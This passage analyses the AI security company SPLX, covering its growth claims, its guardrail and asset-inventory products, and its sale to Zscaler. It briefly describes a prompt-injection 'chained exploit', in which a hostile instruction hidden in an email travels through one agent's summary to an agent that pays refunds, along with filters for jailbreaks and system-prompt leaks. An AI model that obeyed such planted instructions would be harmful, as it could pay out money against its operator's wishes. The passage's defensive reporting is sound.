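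SplxAI did not publish what any of the four tested, how often they tested or what they changed afterwards. Kamber gave Business Insider the best accounts of the product in use, but they involve other organisations, such as Elin.AI. In another case, SplxAI tested a chatbot that gave students career advice and found that it told young women to become secretaries and young men to become business managers. Business Insider did not name the chatbot's operator or report whether the advice improved.

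Deloitte, another large accounting and consulting firm, endorsed SPLX in July 2025. In a release by SPLX (2025), Michael Mosaad, a cybersecurity partner at Deloitte, said that SPLX was supporting Deloitte's move to AI "across our global operations". This suggests that Deloitte used the platform on its own systems, but Mosaad did not say which ones, and the release does not call Deloitte a customer. Consulting firms such as Deloitte and KPMG can also use a testing tool in work for their clients, but neither firm described doing so.

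When it announced its sale in November, SPLX (2025) described its customers as "global enterprises and Fortune 500 organizations" with public chatbots and internal AI systems. None of the four named customers is in the Fortune 500, and neither is Deloitte. The claim to have Fortune 500 customers therefore comes only from the company and from Ek at DNV Ventures. It may well be true, since large companies often refuse to let security suppliers name them, partly to avoid telling attackers what they use.

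On the banner, SplxAI also claims more than 300 tested chatbots and more than 100,000 vulnerabilities found. The chatbot figure can't be read as a number of customers, because one customer can run several chatbots and SplxAI also tested products, such as IKEA's assistant, for publicity. The vulnerability figure depends on what the company counted as a vulnerability. In its benchmark, 1,319 attacks succeeded against a single mock travel assistant. If each successful attack counts separately, 76 such tests would yield more than 100,000.

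### The growth figures

In March 2025 SplxAI reported "127% quarter-over-quarter growth" since launching its platform in August 2024. Growth at that rate multiplies an amount by 2.27 every three months, or by about 5.15 over six months.

In July the company reported 160% growth for the second quarter of 2025, which means growth to 2.6 times the starting level. The table shows both rates applied to three hypothetical starting values, assuming the rates refer to revenue.

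| First quarter (invented) | After one quarter at 127% | After two | After a third, at 160% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $22,700 | $51,500 | $134,000 |
| $100,000 | $227,000 | $515,000 | $1.34 million |
| $1 million | $2.27 million | $5.15 million | $13.4 million |

SplxAI's statements fit all three rows equally well. Without a starting figure, readers cannot tell from the percentages whether the company had a few small contracts or was earning millions.

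SplxAI also did not specify what had grown. SiliconANGLE reported average revenue growth of 127% a quarter, but the company did not use the word "revenue" in its claim. The Recursive more carefully attributed the growth to the company's own data. DNV Ventures, an investor, repeated the percentage without saying what it measured. Its statement has some weight because it had probably seen the accounts.

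The 127% quarterly growth may refer to the number of customers. SplxAI had signed more than 20 large companies by spring 2025, according to DNV Ventures. If it started with about four customers, growth at that rate would give it about nine after one quarter and 21 after two, which is consistent with DNV Ventures' figure. However, revenue could have grown at the same rate.

Reported growth also depends on the starting period. If the company used calendar quarters, an August launch would leave at most two months of platform sales in the first period. Steady sales of $10,000 a month from 1 August, for example, would total $20,000 in the third quarter and $30,000 in the fourth, an increase of 50%. DNV Ventures dated the launch to September. With a launch on 1 September, the same monthly sales would produce growth of 200%.

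By 26 March 2025 the company also had very few quarters to measure. It could have compared the third quarter of 2024 with the fourth, and the fourth with the first quarter of 2025, which had five days left. Including income from the company's earlier manual testing would have raised the starting figure and lowered the growth rate, but SplxAI did not say whether it had included that income. It was still using the 127% figure in May, in the title of its notes to a podcast with Kamber.

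According to the July release, the company also signed five new Fortune 500 customers in the second quarter. If it had started the quarter with 20 customers, 160% customer growth would have required 32 new ones, while five would be growth of only 25%. Either many smaller customers joined in the same three months, or the 160% referred to something else, most likely revenue. A few large contracts can more than double a small company's revenue.

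SPLX also claimed a "100% success rate" that quarter in bake-offs, where a buyer compares rival products side by side, and in "champion-led" proofs of concept, which are trials sponsored by someone at the customer who already favours the product. A sponsor gives the product an advantage, so leaving out trials without one would raise the success rate. The company did not say how many trials there were, and a perfect record means much less if there were only three than if there were 50.

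Zscaler's accounts are the closest thing to an outside check on SPLX's reported growth. The company told its shareholders that the revenue and earnings of its two latest acquisitions, SPLX and Red Canary, were not material, meaning too small to require separate disclosure. This reveals little about SPLX. Zscaler (2025) reported revenue of $788.1 million for that quarter alone, and even Red Canary, which cost 16 times as much as SPLX, was not material.

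Zscaler's estimate of what it had bought is more useful. Zscaler paid $40.6 million for SPLX and attributed $13.0 million of that to technology and $1.1 million to customer relationships, meaning the business it expected from existing customers. Customer relationships made up less than 3% of the price, compared with about 14% for Red Canary. The comparison is rough because Zscaler used a different method for each company and could still revise its estimates. But $1.1 million would be a low value for the customers of a company with many millions in revenue, so the bottom row of the table is unlikely.

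## The new name, the wider product and the sale

SplxAI shortened its name to SPLX on 30 July 2025. On the same day it began selling guardrails, the kind of filter it had criticised in March. It added an inventory of customers' AI systems in September, and Zscaler bought the company at the end of October.

### From SplxAI to SPLX

Kamber said in SPLX's release that the rebrand reflected "our rapid growth, relentless innovation, and clear market leadership". More concretely, he said the company had started with continuous red teaming and now sold a platform meant to protect an AI system from development through to daily use. He did not explain why the company dropped "AI" from its name, and everything it sold still concerned AI.

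The announcement came a few days before Black Hat USA, the security conference in Las Vegas. SPLX planned live demonstrations at a booth in the startup area and invited CISOs, its usual buyers, to a private dinner on 4 August.

The company changed its branding and product range but kept its web address, splx.ai, which matches the old name except for the dot. SplxAI had posted its March funding release there.

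The legal name also seems to have stayed the same. In September, SiliconANGLE's *SPLX launches AI Asset Management to map and secure enterprise AI stacks* (2025) still called the company "SplxAI Inc.", and Zscaler's quarterly report to American regulators lists the company it bought as "SPLXAI Inc." Kamber signed SPLX's November post about the sale as chief executive of "SPLX Inc.", but a regulatory filing is better evidence of a legal name than a signature on a blog post.

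The filing describes SPLXAI Inc. as incorporated in the United States, so an American company existed alongside SplxAI d.o.o., the Croatian company that had applied for the trademark. Zscaler does not mention the Croatian company, but it would have had little reason to buy the American one unless the purchase also gave it control of product development in Croatia.

### How AI Runtime Protection worked

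SPLX launched AI Runtime Protection along with its new name. Unlike Probe, the product checked real conversations as they happened. The fictional bank from the earlier examples could use it for its public chatbot.

The bank's staff first create a policy, a set of rules for messages to and from the chatbot. They write it on SPLX's platform, but a separate service checks the messages, according to SPLX's *Getting Started*. The platform gives the policy an identification number, and the staff then connect the chatbot to the service. The rules can cover jailbreaks, prompt injection, leaks of the system prompt and the exposure of personal data. Staff can also describe forbidden topics in ordinary language, and the bank forbids the chatbot to recommend a rival.

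When a customer writes to the chatbot, the service compares the message with the rules for inputs. If nothing matches, the model receives the message and writes an answer, which the service checks before the customer sees it. The second check is needed because an innocent question can produce a bad answer. For example, if a customer asks a bank's chatbot "Where can I get a cheap mortgage?", the model might recommend a competitor.

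If a message breaks a rule, the service can block it or flag it for staff. SPLX's *AI Runtime Protection* also advertises a log of each blocked or flagged message, with the time, the rule's threshold and a "similarity score". The score presumably measures how closely the message resembles what the rule forbids. Staff can adjust the threshold at which the filter reacts.

Suppose the bank blocks any message that scores 0.80 or more against its rule on competitors. A request to list cheaper banks scores 0.84, so the service blocks it. A customer who wants to move a mortgage from another bank mentions the same rival and scores 0.77, so the message goes through. If staff lower the threshold to 0.75 to catch more attacks, the service will block that customer's message too. SPLX let customers correct the filter's mistakes and exempt messages they knew to be safe, which would help in cases like this.

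Even a small false-alarm rate matters because attacks are rare. If the bank's chatbot receives 10,000 messages a day and ten of them are attacks, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary messages will block about 100 of them. Even if it caught every attack, it would block about ten ordinary messages for each one. SPLX gave no detection rate or false-alarm rate in its release or on the product page, and no measurement to support its promise of "near-zero latency", meaning almost no added delay.

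The launch also included Analyze with AI, which summarised Probe's results and helped staff decide what to repair first. SPLX said Probe could produce thousands of successful attacks on one system. That is more than a security team can read, and many of the attacks probably exploit the same few weaknesses.

### Selling what it had criticised

In March the company was urging developers to take what SiliconANGLE called a more offensive approach, attacking their systems to find weaknesses and then fixing them. Techflie (2025), a blog that carried Business Insider's article on the seed round, said that better system prompts reduce the need for guardrails later. Four months later, SPLX said that deploying an AI assistant or agent "always carries risk", even after extensive red teaming, because malicious users will keep trying.

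This is a good reason to combine the two, but it was equally true in March, when SplxAI had no guardrails to sell. The company probably added the new product more because customers wanted it than because of anything it had learned about the limits of testing.

In March, SPLX had complained about badly trained filters, not filters in general, so it had not completely reversed its position. Adjustable thresholds were at least an attempt to address that complaint.

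MSSP Alert's *Startup SPLX Expands AI Security Platform with Runtime Protection Tool* quotes Kamber describing the change as a shift from "point-in-time assessments to continuous AI security". The company had also called Probe's automated testing continuous, but those tests ran on a schedule, while the filter checked each message.

He also described a "chained exploit", in which a bad input can pass from one agent to another and do more harm at each step. At the invented bank, one agent might summarise customers' emails for another that pays refunds. A hostile instruction hidden in an email could survive in the summary and reach the second agent as if it came from the first. Filtering the messages between the two agents would give a second chance to catch it.

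A filter that runs all the time also suits managed security providers, which handle security for other companies. Kamber called the providers critical to SPLX's sales plans and cited a partnership with World Wide Technology, a large American technology supplier.

The company linked testing and filtering most closely after the sale, when it released a tool on 24 November 2025 that turned Probe's results into draft rules for a guardrail (SPLX, *Introducing Policy Generator*, 2025). The tool also used the test settings, such as the confidential parts of the system prompt and any "canary words". A canary word is an unusual word planted in a confidential text so that its appearance elsewhere reveals a leak. If the bank hides the made-up word "velbrant" in its loan rules, a guardrail can block any answer that contains it.

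Customers could apply the draft rules in SPLX's own guardrail or convert them for use in Zscaler's, Amazon's or Microsoft's. This was useful for companies that already paid for another guardrail. It also made the earlier dispute over testing versus guardrails seem less important, because customers could use Probe to improve whichever guardrail they had.

Running Probe again would be a weak check on rules written from its results, just as it was a weak check on the hardened prompts. A fairer check would use attacks written by someone who had seen neither the tests nor the rules.

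### AI Asset Management

On 10 September 2025 SPLX launched AI Asset Management, which listed the AI components a company was using and checked them for weaknesses. Kamber said in SPLX's release that most large companies "don't even know what models and workflows are active across their stack". He cited no survey, but the claim is plausible because a developer can add a language model to a program with a few lines of code and without a purchase order.

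The product grew out of Agentic Radar, the company's free tool for mapping agents from their code. At its launch in March, the tool could read agents built with four common toolkits: OpenAI's Agents SDK, CrewAI, LangGraph and n8n, according to SplxAI. The paid product kept the map and added scores for each model, a search for tool servers and reports organized by published standards. SPLX also listed vulnerability detection as an addition, although Agentic Radar already checked agents' tools for known vulnerabilities. Gojsalić said the free tool would continue as a separate open-source project.

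The product centred on an "AI bill of materials". In manufacturing, a bill of materials lists the parts of a product. Here the parts include models, agents and MCP servers, which are programs that offer agents tools or data through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. A short inventory for the invented bank might look like this.

| Component | Type | Where the bank uses it | What the bank learns |
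|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Model | Public chatbot | Its benchmark scores |
| GPT-5 | Model | Refund agent | Lower benchmark scores than GPT-4o |
| Refund agent | Agent | Customer service | It can pay a refund after reading an email, with no check in between |
| Account-records server | MCP server | Refund agent | It answers requests from any program on the bank's network |
| An older open model | Model | A marketing trial that everyone has forgotten | It is still running |

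The list is most useful when something goes wrong. If researchers publish a new attack on GPT-5, the bank can see at once that its refund agent uses that model. The last row may be the most valuable, because it shows a model that the bank had forgotten and so would not have tested.

SPLX linked each model to benchmark scores in SPLX's own database, which used the same categories as its GPT-5 test. GPT-4o's scores in that test depended heavily on the system prompt, so the bank would still need to test its own chatbot with its own prompt and filters.

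A scan of the bank's own systems also misses some of what its staff do with AI. An employee who pastes customer records into a public chatbot, for example, leaves no trace in the bank's code. Zscaler was better placed to notice this, because companies route their employees' internet traffic through its service.

### The sale to Zscaler

Zscaler announced the purchase on 3 November 2025, about seven months after the seed round. CRN's *Zscaler Acquires SPLX To Boost AI Security, Governance* (2025) reported that the terms were undisclosed. Zscaler's next quarterly report dates the purchase to 31 October and gives the price as $40.6 million in cash.

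Some SPLX employees also received restricted Zscaler shares, worth $16.6 million when granted, on condition that they stayed. These bring the total to $57.2 million, but Zscaler accounts for them as pay for future work, not part of the price. Its results for the quarter and the next one therefore exclude them from the combined price of SPLX and Red Canary, the security company it had bought in August, which they put at $692.0 million.

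Zscaler appears to have placed a high value on keeping SPLX's employees. The shares it gave to employees were worth about 41% of the cash price, compared with 3% for Red Canary. Zscaler also recorded $32.2 million of goodwill, which is the part of a price that a buyer cannot assign to identifiable assets such as software or contracts. It attributed the goodwill mainly to SPLX's workforce and the expected benefits of combining the two businesses. Zscaler did not name the employees who received shares or say how many there were.

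Zscaler's main business is "zero trust" security, which checks whether each user or program may reach a particular resource instead of trusting everything inside a company's network. Its chief executive, Jay Chaudhry, had told CRN in October that AI security would be the company's "third big area", after zero trust and security operations. He saw the biggest opportunity in extending Zscaler's existing controls on people to AI agents.

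In its announcement, Zscaler (2025) emphasised SPLX's asset discovery, automated red teaming and governance. Zscaler could already find public AI services in use at a company, and SPLX's tools extended the search to private models, code and MCP servers. Zscaler lacked the testing that SplxAI had started with, but it had its own guardrails, so the product SPLX had launched with its new name was probably among the less important parts of the purchase.

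The Recursive's *From Seed to Exit* cites a report by CyberEdge Group, a research and marketing firm, that described SPLX's technology as highly sought after, but the article mentions no other bidder. Kamber said Zscaler would give SPLX more reach and infrastructure. He wrote that the two companies had shared a vision "from our very first conversation", but did not mention that he used to work at Zscaler.

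### After the sale

The company kept the SPLX name for at least three weeks after the sale, using it for Policy Generator on 24 November. Zscaler's name later replaced it. The product directory CyberSecTools lists the guardrail as *Zscaler AI Runtime Protection*, "formerly SPLX". According to SecurityBrief, Zscaler went on to offer an AI Security Suite that included asset management, automated red teaming, prompt hardening and runtime guardrails. These features closely match SPLX's range.

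It is less clear what the founders did after the sale. Kamber still called himself chief executive of SPLX when he announced it, and neither company's announcement mentioned a position at Zscaler for him or Gojsalić.

In an undated job advertisement, *Fullstack Engineer*, Zscaler sought a programmer to help build its "next-generation AI Red Teaming platform" on site in Zagreb or Split. Zscaler was therefore still developing the technology in Croatia, though the advertisement does not show how many of SPLX's employees had stayed. The two locations also suggest that the reports placing SplxAI in Zagreb and in Split may both have had some basis.

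On 23 November 2026 CrowdStrike, an American company whose software protects devices and cloud applications, agreed to buy Zscaler for about $43.9 billion in shares. Zscaler's shareholders would receive 1.135 CrowdStrike shares for each of theirs. Earlier that month CrowdStrike had announced the purchase of two other AI security companies, Fiddler AI and Dreadnode, so CrowdStrike may end up with several products that do similar work.

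Both boards have approved CrowdStrike's purchase of Zscaler, but shareholders and regulators have not, according to Otto (2026) in *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion*. The companies expect to complete the deal between August 2027 and January 2028, the second half of CrowdStrike's 2028 fiscal year.
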